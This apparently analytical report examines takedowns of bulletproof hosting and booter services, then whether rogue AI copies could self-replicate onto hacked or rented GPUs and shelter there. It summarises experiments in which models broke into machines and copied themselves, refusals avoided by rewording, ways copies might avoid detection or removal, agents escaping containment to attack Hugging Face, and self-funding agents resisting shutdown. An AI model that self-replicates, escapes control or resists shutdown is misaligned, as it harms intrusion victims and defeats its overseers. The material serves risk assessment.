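Virtualine responded within hours, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*. Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain, virtualine.org, and told its Telegram followers that their data was safe. The letter's author wrote that they "could rebrand, build a new website, and carry on", perhaps in a day or less. The assurance about data is hard to reconcile with what the Dutch police say they hold. The rebranding claim is more believable, since a new website is cheap, but a host that wants to keep its customers would make that claim whether or not it was true.

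Early evidence on Virtualine's network is mixed. The security company Silent Push found parts of the network still reachable, but very few other networks were carrying its routes, which usually means that an operator is in serious trouble. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, calculated that Virtualine had received close to a fifth of the illicit money going to the bulletproof hosts TRM tracked in 2026, more than any other host. TRM also cautioned that customers might still be able to reach the underlying machines, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). The Justice Department's announcement described Virtualine as still hosting the second site it had helped to build.

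### McColo

The best-known disconnection of a host was that of McColo, a company in California. Its machines included the control servers of several large botnets that sent much of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008 its two main upstream providers cut it off, without police or court involvement, after a Washington Post journalist showed them evidence that security researchers had collected.

Spam fell within hours of McColo's disconnection, because the hijacked computers that sent it stopped receiving instructions. Estimates at the time put the fall at between about half and three-quarters, but they came from email-filtering companies, each of which counted only the messages its own customers received. The hijacked computers remained infected, so their controllers needed only new servers and a way to reconnect. Some controllers got a chance to move a few days after the disconnection, when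 McColo briefly regained a connection through another carrier. By the spring of 2009, roughly four months on, spam was back at about its old level.

The fall was so large partly because so many botnets depended on one company. Few bulletproof hosts now have that many botnets relying on them, so cutting off a single host would probably have less effect.

### Booters

A booter is a website that launches DDoS attacks for a fee, starting at a few dollars a month. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which cut their revenue sharply and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. In December 2018 an international police operation seized the domains of 15 booters. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) found in *DDoS Hide & Seek* that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter soon resumed business at a new domain. Cambridge researchers studying the same operation found that attacks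 took about six weeks to recover.

A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured its effects. Some of the researchers had helped the police by monitoring and ranking booters beforehand, which gave them unusually good data but also a stake in the operation. Their findings were still unflattering.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Those that came back under new domains got 80 to 90% fewer visits than their old sites had.

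The researchers then counted attacks in four datasets. One network of decoy machines recorded a fall in weekly attacks from about 45,000 to 25,000, and another recorded a fall from about 80,000 to 40,000. The network-security company NETSCOUT recorded a fall from about 100,000 to 70,000 in the kind of attack that booters typically sell. The booters' own published totals fell from about 55 million to 45 million. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40%, and it lasted at most about six weeks in every dataset. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets also show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

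On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. All 11 came back, half of them within 42 hours, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The operators took a median of two hours to get a working site running after registering a new domain, down from eight. They had also begun moving away from US companies, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in December but 69% of those seized in May.

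The number of attacks recovered even though the seized booters did not regain their old traffic. Two large booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both operations. Small new booters also opened, and Vu and colleagues suggest that some users may have switched to other kinds of attack.

A cheaper campaign aimed at customers worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that using one was illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

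Booters, which sell DDoS attacks, are still operating. In September 2026 the FBI seized the domains of NightmareStresser, which officials call one of the longest-running booters, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (2026). By then US prosecutors in Anchorage and Los Angeles had spent eight years pursuing such services, charging 12 people and seizing more than 100 domains.

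### Lost AS numbers and displaced customers

Silent Push told Help Net Security that 50 of the bulletproof hosts it tracks had lost their AS numbers in the 12 months to late October 2026. It said in an older document that it monitors more than 200 such hosts, so up to a quarter of them may have been affected. The losses suggest that these businesses can be disrupted.

The published figure does not show why each host lost its AS number. A registry may have withdrawn it, or the owner may have let it go. By May 2026 Stark's original AS announced no routes and could have been mistaken for a network that had been shut down, but its customers' traffic had moved to the WorkTitans AS months earlier. The count also does not show how many hosts obtained a new number, or whether any of their customers went offline. One operator with several companies could account for several losses. To judge the effect,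 somebody would have to follow the 50 hosts' addresses and customers for some months afterwards.

The US sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, on 1 July 2025. On 20 July, Silent Push saw some of Aeza's address ranges begin moving to an autonomous system run by another company, Hypercore.

When a service closes, its customers often move to a competitor. Residential proxy services pass customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. After Google took legal action against one such service, IPIDEA, in early 2026, a rival called NetNut gained many customers, according to a researcher quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut. Customers of bulletproof hosts may move in the same way. After the host CrazyRDP disappeared, Spamhaus expected criminals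 to move their servers and named Virtualine among the likely replacements. TRM Labs' figures on Virtualine's income in 2026 fit that prediction, but they don't show where its customers came from.

Police have also closed services that hid criminals' traffic without hosting their servers. In March 2026 authorities from eight countries seized 34 domains and 23 servers belonging to SocksEscort, which sold access to infected home routers. In May Operation Saffron obtained the entire user database of an anonymisation service that more than 25 ransomware groups had used, according to Tech Times. A user database may be more useful to investigators than the servers, because they can keep pursuing customers who have moved to another service.

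### Which actions lasted?

| Action | What the host or site lost | Measured effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Its upstream connections | Spam fell by half to three-quarters | Old level after about four months |
| Booters, December 2018 | 15 domains | Attacks fell | Old level after about six weeks |
| Booters, December 2022 | 49 domains, seven people arrested | Attacks fell by 20–40% | Old level after about six weeks, but 23 of 48 sites never returned |
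| Booters, May 2023 | 13 domains | No clear fall | All 11 sites returned |
| Stark, May 2025 | Legal access to EU business | No lasting disruption | New brand after nine days |
| Stark, May 2026 | More than 800 servers, two people arrested | A third of recently used address ranges gone after eight days | Scanning continued |
| Virtualine, October 2026 | Domain, dozens of servers, cryptocurrency | Network barely reachable | Operator says it could rebrand |

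Names were the easiest thing to replace. Stark had a new one in nine days, and half of the returning booters had one in less than a day. Losing its name still hurts a booter, because customers have to find the new website before they can buy anything. Hosting customers may hardly notice a new company name if their servers keep running at the same addresses, which probably explains why Stark lost so little in 2025.

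Financial pressure has had less lasting effect than one might expect. PayPal's withdrawal hurt the booters until they switched to cryptocurrency, and the sanctions on Stark froze assets but didn't stop the service. Police have now seized cryptocurrency from Virtualine, but outsiders can't tell whether the loss was serious without knowing how much it had left.

The largest and longest measured fall came when McColo's connections were cut. Upstream providers may still be a weak point. One German company, aurologic, has carried traffic for the bulletproof hosts Virtualine, Aeza and Railnet, according to Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*. If aurologic dropped all three at once, each would have to find another carrier. But McColo's customers had recovered after about four months, and they had far less practice at moving than today's hosts do.

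The seizures of machines destroyed data and took hundreds of virtual servers offline, and a host cannot reverse that by changing its company name. These seizures are too recent to compare with the older cases. The arrests may matter more, since an arrested operator cannot easily rebuild. Messages from the booters give some direct evidence of this. The day after the December 2022 seizures, one person wrote that their illegal income was risky and unsustainable because more police action was coming. Others offered their source code for sale or looked for ordinary programming work. But only two of the 23 booters that never returned explicitly gave up, so the reasons for most of the closures are unknown.

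The evidence doesn't show which measure had which effect, because the authorities usually used several together. In December 2022 they seized domains, made arrests and set up fake booters to unsettle customers, all just before Christmas. They also chose the largest booters, so the smaller ones they left alone are a poor comparison. The failure of the May 2023 seizures doesn't prove that domain seizures never work, because most of the booters involved had a record of coming back. The figures for the cases also measure different things. Spam and attack counts show how much crime continued, while address ranges and AS numbers show whether a particular network survived.

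None of these raids reached machines in an uncooperative country. Stark's main servers and Virtualine's were in the Netherlands, where police could enter the data centre. Stark's owners chose a location with fast connections to the Amsterdam and Frankfurt internet exchanges, and ELLIO notes that attacks from machines inside Europe are also harder to recognise as hostile. Spamhaus thinks most of the likely replacements for CrazyRDP are physically in Western countries too. Much of the business has therefore operated within reach of cooperative police, who were delayed partly by having to identify the companies and build a case.

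The part of Stark's business that moved to Moscow, UFO Hosting, gives limited evidence of what happens elsewhere. When ELLIO checked on 26 May 2026, eight days after Dutch investigators had emptied the racks in the Netherlands, UFO Hosting was still online and sending a low level of scans. Media Land, also based in Russia, kept operating after Western sanctions.

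## Could copies of an AI system run on such servers?

A bulletproof host that stays online in Russia is useful to a rogue AI copy only if its machines can run it. Most of the servers these hosts rent out would be poorly suited to this. Phishing pages and botnet control servers need very little computing, so a cheap virtual server is enough. A language model, the type of AI that produces text and computer code, needs much more expensive hardware.

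### What a copy needs

A model's weights have to be in memory close to the processor while it runs, because producing each word takes calculations with billions of weights. Ordinary processors do this slowly. Graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, are much faster, but each has a fixed amount of memory, so a large model has to be split across several.

The memory a model needs grows with its number of parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, ran on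 a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. The much larger GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, so twelve H100s could not hold it.

A running copy uses little bandwidth, since it mostly exchanges text. Making another copy takes more, because moving 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit one. Electricity matters only with large numbers of GPUs. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, so a thousand of them need 0.4 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A commercial data centre can supply that, but an ordinary office can't.

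It is unclear how many bulletproof hosts could offer such machines. Their customers have had little reason to ask for GPUs, and the published accounts of MaxiDed, Stark and Virtualine describe only physical and virtual servers. A host that resells capacity from legitimate cloud companies could also resell their GPUs, but the copy would then run on a machine owned by a company likely to act on complaints. A host with its own premises, as Media Land seems to have had, would need to buy the GPUs, and Western export controls restrict sales of advanced ones to Russia.

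### What a thousand copies would cost

Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100 at $1–2 an hour. At that price, a thousand copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, each on its own A100, would cost $24,000–48,000 a day, or about $8.8–17.5 million a year. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has calculated that an H100 able to do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times its current spot price. That implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour for the H100, a faster chip than the A100, so the estimate for a thousand copies may be a little high.

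MaxiDed's total revenue of $3.4 million would pay to run the thousand copies for 71 to 142 days. A rogue population of that size would be a much bigger customer than any that a host like MaxiDed ever had, and the host could not afford to supply it on credit.

A few copies are far easier to pay for. One copy costs $24–48 a day, so $1,000 in cryptocurrency would keep it running for three to six weeks. After that it would have to earn enough to pay its rent, and Air and colleagues did not test whether a model could. Patel also expects GPU prices to rise as models become more capable, because each chip will then earn more for whoever rents it. If he is right, rogue copies good enough to do paid work would compete for GPUs with companies using equally good models.

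Stolen computing costs the thief nothing, and most research on self-replication has looked at that route.

### Palisade's hacking experiment

Earlier experiments tested the steps of self-replication separately, or gave the AI agent access to the second machine at the start. In 2025 a team led by Pan reported that a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had that access. The same year Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on separate tasks. The best did well at obtaining computing power, for example by using a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

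Air and colleagues, most of them at Palisade Research, a Californian AI safety group, combined the steps and added a break-in. Each run used two containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application in which the researchers had planted a security flaw. They prompted the agent to break into the target, find login details there, and install a copy of the model and its harness, the software that lets a model run commands. Nobody intervened after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, using 22 versions of the prompt and four common types of flaw.

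The open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those weights on their own systems. These models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, so their results measure only skill at breaking in and setting up a model.

Some models often refused the task. The results for the simplest target were:

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
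|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates, to 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. But refusals would offer little protection against someone who wanted to spread an open-weight model. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, rewording the task often avoided a refusal, and further training can undo a published model's safety training entirely.

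The Claude models rarely failed at breaking in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, and left six working copies. The failures came when the models tried to move the weights or get the copy running, steps at which the AI Security Institute had also found models weak. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context. Better software around the model might fix both problems.

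Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that this trend was the really new part of the study. Each model's rate is based on a few dozen runs, so small differences between models mean little, but a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

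### Four machines in four countries

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make copies of its own. In the containers, they started new runs from the machines that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had successfully set up. Copies succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, against new targets with different flaws. These rates apply only when the previous step has worked, so a full chain of three would be much rarer.

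They also ran a chain on rented virtual machines outside the containers. The first machine was in Canada, and the others were in the United States, Finland and India, from three commercial providers. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to the one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The last copy was working when the team ended the experiment.

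This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. If the model's 33% success rate on the simplest target held at every step, three steps in a row would work about once in 27 attempts. An agent that could retry at each step would succeed more often.

The borders did not hinder the copies, which needed only an internet connection. To remove every copy, though, police would need a court or a cooperative company in each of the four countries. In this case that would have been easy, since the machines belonged to ordinary cloud companies that could have switched them off themselves.

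### How realistic the test was

Every target had one planted, low-difficulty flaw and none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The login details were stored inside the web application, which is rare in practice. The prompt named the target, so no agent had to search for one. The target always had a GPU large enough for the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

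The agents were also following instructions. A model could become a rogue copy by acting on its own initiative, but the AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, as Air and colleagues note. Models have tried to copy their weights elsewhere in experiments designed to provoke it. A person could also deliberately release a self-copying agent and lose the ability to stop it, at which point its copies would be rogue. This would require no motive on the model's part, and the open-weight models in the study are already public.

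Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the results would look much less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that he compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine hacked would be conspicuous.

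The objection is strong for most company networks, but those are poor targets because most of their machines have no suitable GPU. Machines that do have one are often used for AI work, where large model files arrive regularly. Air and colleagues make this point and add that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. But Mandiant's figure covers intrusions of every kind, and the owner of an expensive GPU may well notice sooner that somebody else is using it.

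Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow have since built a similar program. It is a worm, meaning that it spreads from computer to computer, and it ran an open-weight model on a single hijacked A100. According to Clark, it identified flaws about 80% of the time, exploited those it had found about 53% of the time, and then copied itself in 88% of cases, so it completed all three steps about 37% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with Palisade's because the team gave the worm ready-made tools for finding machines, breaking in and copying itself. They tested it on an isolated network.

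### Copies on cheap devices

The shortage of vulnerable machines with GPUs would matter less if a model could run on ordinary household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this for Anthropic. They looked at badly secured devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes, small computers that connect a television to the internet. Criminals already use such devices in bulk. The Kimwolf botnet, made up largely of these boxes, had infected more than two million devices at its peak.

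In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. When the model could pass notes on its attempts to the next generation, its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Conventional malware usually carries instructions for particular devices, so a program that can work out instructions for other devices itself could spread more widely.

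In another experiment, the team split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, far slower than a person reads.

For the complete sequence, Zhou and Freeman used eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices and accepted commands without a password. GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to all eight machines in four of five trials and to seven in the other. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout because it was far too big for the devices. No other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

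So only models too large for the devices could manage the whole process. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to catch up soon. They project from past improvement in general ability that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's present level by the end of 2026. General ability is an indirect measure of skill at this task, and the test left out real security controls. Palisade's result makes the projection more believable, since a 27-billion-parameter model completed a chain of copies in its test, although it ran on a data-centre GPU.

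Even a capable small model would spread slowly on such hardware. Based on the boxes' measured speed, Zhou and Freeman estimated that setting up a model on a new host would take 28–51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours for Gemma. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work even at the fastest of these speeds, but a growing number of copies would share that work. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy could become 133,000 in about 51 days, under the generous assumptions that nobody removed any and vulnerable devices did not run out.

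Zhou and Freeman reached their estimate of 133,000 copies by assuming a network the size of Kimwolf, with 15 devices to each copy of Gemma. Together, the devices would do about as much work as 40 H100s, which would cost about $1,800 a day to rent at the price implied by Patel's figure. Anyone with a modest budget would therefore do better to rent computing power than to hijack two million TV boxes for it, although the boxes have the advantage that no single company could switch them all off.

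Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it does not publish, so a warning about open-weight models suits its business. Its measurements nonetheless give little support to the more dramatic version of the threat. Zhou and Freeman concede that they did not show a model spreading by itself between real household devices. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they mention other forms that replication could take, including a model that breaks into data centres quickly and one that tricks people out of cloud computing credits.

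### Whose machine is it?

Whether a copy would need a safe haven depends largely on who owns the machine and whether the owner wants the copy gone.

A copy on a rented GPU would look to the provider like any other customer, because running language models is one of the main reasons people rent GPUs. The provider could close the account, but it would have little reason to as long as nobody complained and the payments arrived, so a copy could stay with an ordinary cloud company in a cooperative country. Most of MaxiDed's servers lasted until the rental ended, and a copy that attacked nobody would attract fewer complaints than MaxiDed's customers did. A bulletproof host would become useful once complaints arrived or ordinary providers started checking what their GPU customers were doing.

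The owner of a hijacked machine is a victim and will usually want the copy removed. This is as true of a Russian company as of a Dutch one, so the country's attitude to foreign police matters less. But owners may not know about the copy. Most people with an infected TV box would never notice, and the manufacturer may not be answering complaints. The number of machines and the indifference of their owners would protect the copies, rather than a safe haven in the usual sense.

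A haven would help most if the copy ran on hardware that was bought rather than rented. An AI system would need a person or company, whether paid, deceived or sympathetic, to buy the GPUs, take delivery and plug them in. After that, no landlord or victim would have a reason to remove the copy. Stopping it would require cutting its power or internet connection or sending in the police, and an uncooperative state could block all of these on its own territory. The hardware need not be large. Air and colleagues expect both of the smaller Qwen3.6 models to fit on the best graphics cards sold for gaming.

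Agents running on the developer's own machines are a separate case, and they caused the best-known incident of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. METR, a US organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended, and moved to contain them. As far as is publicly known, the agents had not taken the weights of the models they ran on, so OpenAI could stop them without asking another company or government to shut anything down. The episode shows that agents can attack outsiders before their developer notices, but it is little evidence of how hard it would be to remove copies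 that the developer does not control.

The need to steal the weights would be an additional obstacle for rogue copies of a leading company's best models, but not for copies of open-weight models. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. A population of copies that relied on downloads would be easier to disrupt because Hugging Face could remove the file, but anyone who already had the weights could pass them on.

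### Would hidden copies be hard to shut down?

In 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* described the general threat of AI agents that acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It argued that authorities would struggle to eliminate copies spread over many hidden clusters of machines. No model could carry out all these steps at the time, so the argument concerned what would happen once one could.

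*The Closing Window* (2026) takes a similar view of models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If such a model could replicate and adapt by itself, shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult. Even if only a small group had the weights, authorities would find it very hard to check that nobody had made further copies. The paper also accepts that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being able to do much harm. The small models in the Palisade and Anthropic experiments might well be of that type.

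Other researchers doubt that the copies could stay hidden. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that today's large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about household devices, since a model split across 15 TV boxes has to send data between them constantly, and that traffic is easy to recognise.

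These doubts are most convincing for copies on hijacked machines, where large transfers and heavy processor use are out of place. They are weaker for rented machines, because cloud companies expect GPU customers to move large files and run their chips day and night. Traffic alone would not reveal that a customer had no human behind it, so an investigator would need payment records, account details or evidence of what the copy was doing to others.

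Detection also doesn't always lead to prompt removal. Investigators knew where much of Stark's network was for a year before Dutch police removed the servers. METR's argument is strongest for copies whose location is unknown, but copies in known locations could also last a long time if nobody with power over the machines was willing to act.

Researchers disagree about how close current AI systems are to surviving in this way. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June study of how to detect AI systems that escape control, states that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously using publicly available techniques. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. The two 2025 studies it weighs, Pan's and the AI Security Institute's, point in opposite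 directions, and it finds that neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period while also having to obtain resources and avoid detection.

Palisade's experiment addresses part of that criticism by combining the break-in, the transfer and the next copy's attack in one process. But its copies did not have to find their own targets, pay for anything or survive an attempt to remove them, and the longest chain ran for less than three hours. Criminal hosts have kept servers online for years with people to answer complaints, open new accounts and move customers. A rogue copy would have to do that work itself or find somebody to do it.

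## Would a host or a government shelter a rogue AI?

A bulletproof host could unknowingly shelter a rogue AI copy, because it may know its customers only by a username and a cryptocurrency payment. A copy that ordered a GPU server, paid in advance and answered messages politely would look like a good customer.

### What would a host notice?

In Ånestrand's (2025) variation on the *AI 2027* forecasting scenario, several accounts buy large amounts of computing power from a provider, pay in cryptocurrency and run programs that need an extraordinary amount of memory, because the escaped model is very large. The provider concludes from this that its customer may be a highly capable AI. A smaller model would not need so much memory, which is the most telling sign. The 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's experiment needed only one GPU, and thousands of legitimate customers rent just one.

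A suspicious host could inspect the machine because it controls the hardware. Finding the weights of a public model would prove little, but a stored instruction to make further copies would be much better evidence of a rogue AI. The copy might prevent this search by running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that these environments can conceal a program and the data going in and out. The host would still see the payments, the electricity use and the volume of traffic.

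Whether a host would object to an AI customer depends mostly on money. MaxiDed's staff reinstalled a botnet operator's server within minutes, so they probably would not have objected to an AI. A host's own rules are also weak protection, if prosecutors are right that Virtualine helped a forum that its rules banned.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the provider or one of its employees has a different reason to keep quiet. The authorities would probably confiscate the machines without compensation, so whoever discovers the AI copies its weights and sells access to them on criminal marketplaces. This is fiction, but the incentive is believable if the model came from a leading company that keeps its weights secret, since nobody would pay a criminal for weights that anyone can download. A copy of a valuable model would therefore be at particular risk with a criminal host, which could sell it, alter it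 or switch it off, and the copy could not complain to a court.

A host might also evict the copy out of self-interest. An AI skilled at breaking into computers would be running on the same network as the host's customer records and cryptocurrency. It could draw far more police attention than a phishing page, and the host's address brokers and upstream providers might drop the host to protect themselves. These reasons only become pressing once the copy has been noticed, and by then it may have moved some successors elsewhere.

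Honest companies could get better at recognising such customers by sharing information. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations proposed a common system for tracking and reporting rogue agents, according to AI Central's *Agents Attack*. Bulletproof hosts would have no reason to join it, but the companies whose servers they resell might.

### A copy that breaks no law

People who write about escaped models have argued online about whether anyone would remove a copy that rents GPUs from a large American cloud company, earns money by writing software, pays its bills and attacks nobody.

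Some doubt that a host would shut down a rogue AI because of a complaint. Running an AI program on a rented server is not in itself a crime, and a cloud company's staff care more about unpaid bills than about a stranger's claim that a paying customer isn't human. The stranger may have no way to prove it, since a person may have signed for the account or the AI may operate through a company. Some legal scholars believe that a US limited liability company can continue without any human member, although others dispute this. If it can, the copy could have a business name, a contract and no obvious legal defect to cite in a complaint.

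The other side replies that a cloud company can close an account even if no crime has been committed, because its contract allows it to. Bad publicity might be enough to make it do so. Payment companies could also insist that it close the account, as they have with websites that sell sexual content, and a government that saw the copy as a security threat could apply much more pressure. One writer suggested using copyright law, because the developer probably trained the model on protected material, but admitted that a legal expert would have to judge the idea. On this view, a copy that stayed with one well-known provider would go offline if that provider closed its account.

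Knowing where the weights came from resolves part of the disagreement. If they were stolen from a leading company, that company has a strong legal claim and the police have a theft to investigate. If the model is open-weight, there is no theft and probably no owner who wants it back, so removal depends on whether a company chooses to act.

Large cloud companies with reputations to protect would probably close a rogue AI's account if somebody showed them good evidence. But closing an account only sends the copy to another provider, and merchants on the bulletproof hosting platform MaxiDed had 394 to choose from. One participant in the discussions reported renting three machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, without any identity check. That is an unverified anecdote about one supplier, but a few such suppliers would make refusals elsewhere much less effective.

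A country could decide by law whether to shelter rogue AIs. In Ånestrand's scenario, many states make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, while some states welcome the AIs as extra workers. A state that chose to permit autonomous agents would be a new kind of safe haven. Its government could refuse a foreign request in good faith, without bribery or a secret arrangement, because the conduct would not be a crime under its own law.

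### Agents whose owners want them to survive

A person may also defend the law-abiding copy. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that pay for their own operation without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent would earn money online, keep it in a cryptocurrency wallet, rent its own computing power and start copies of itself with other providers. It would also change its methods when a platform blocked it.

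Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence for AI agents. At the first, a person supplies the accounts and the money, so shutting the agent down is trivial. At the second, the agent's expected income covers its costs, including computing, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, but it still depends on one host. At the third, it can start again elsewhere, and the population survives if new copies begin working at a faster rate than old ones are removed. At the fourth, it can also revise its own tools and strategies and test the changes.

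A host that delays removal helps the copies meet the condition for the third level, even if it eventually complies with every request. If copies last 30 days on average, each has to produce just over one working successor in that time for the population to grow. If providers remove them after three days, each copy has to reproduce ten times as fast.

Income is the weaker part of the case. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, just enough to rent one A100 at the bottom of the price range with nothing left over. In a 2025 test on freelance projects, the best agents completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions.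 But they argue that an agent would need to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time.

People would have ordinary commercial reasons to build an AI agent that is hard to shut down, because a business that relies on agents can lose its income when a platform suspends an account. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, each copy of an agent has its own wallet and sends part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. The developer makes money without paying the bills and may have no switch that turns every copy off. A developer in that position would have good reason to contest account closures, hire a lawyer or lobby a government.

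When a criminal server's owner is arrested, the payments eventually stop, but a self-funding agent would keep paying. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that existing law deals with harm by tracing whoever deployed the system, and that an agent which funds and copies itself may leave no operator to punish. Even when investigators find a person, blame may be hard to assign. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, expects a period in which the law can't yet resolve such cases, citing OpenClaw, open-source software that thousands of people have already used to release agents with much the same default settings.

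In November 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Ben Hayum's report *Sovereign Agents*. It begins with that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Hayum calls those agents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for agents that could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown, according to *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a news report from the Romanian outlet Digi24. An agent could become sovereign because somebody told it to survive, because its task was too long or difficult to finish, or because it worked out that continuing to run was the best way to complete the task.

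The report's example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could pay for its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents were still limited then but have advanced considerably since. He warns that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to shut them down. This is nearly true by definition. The warning needs evidence that agents could build and pay for such infrastructure.

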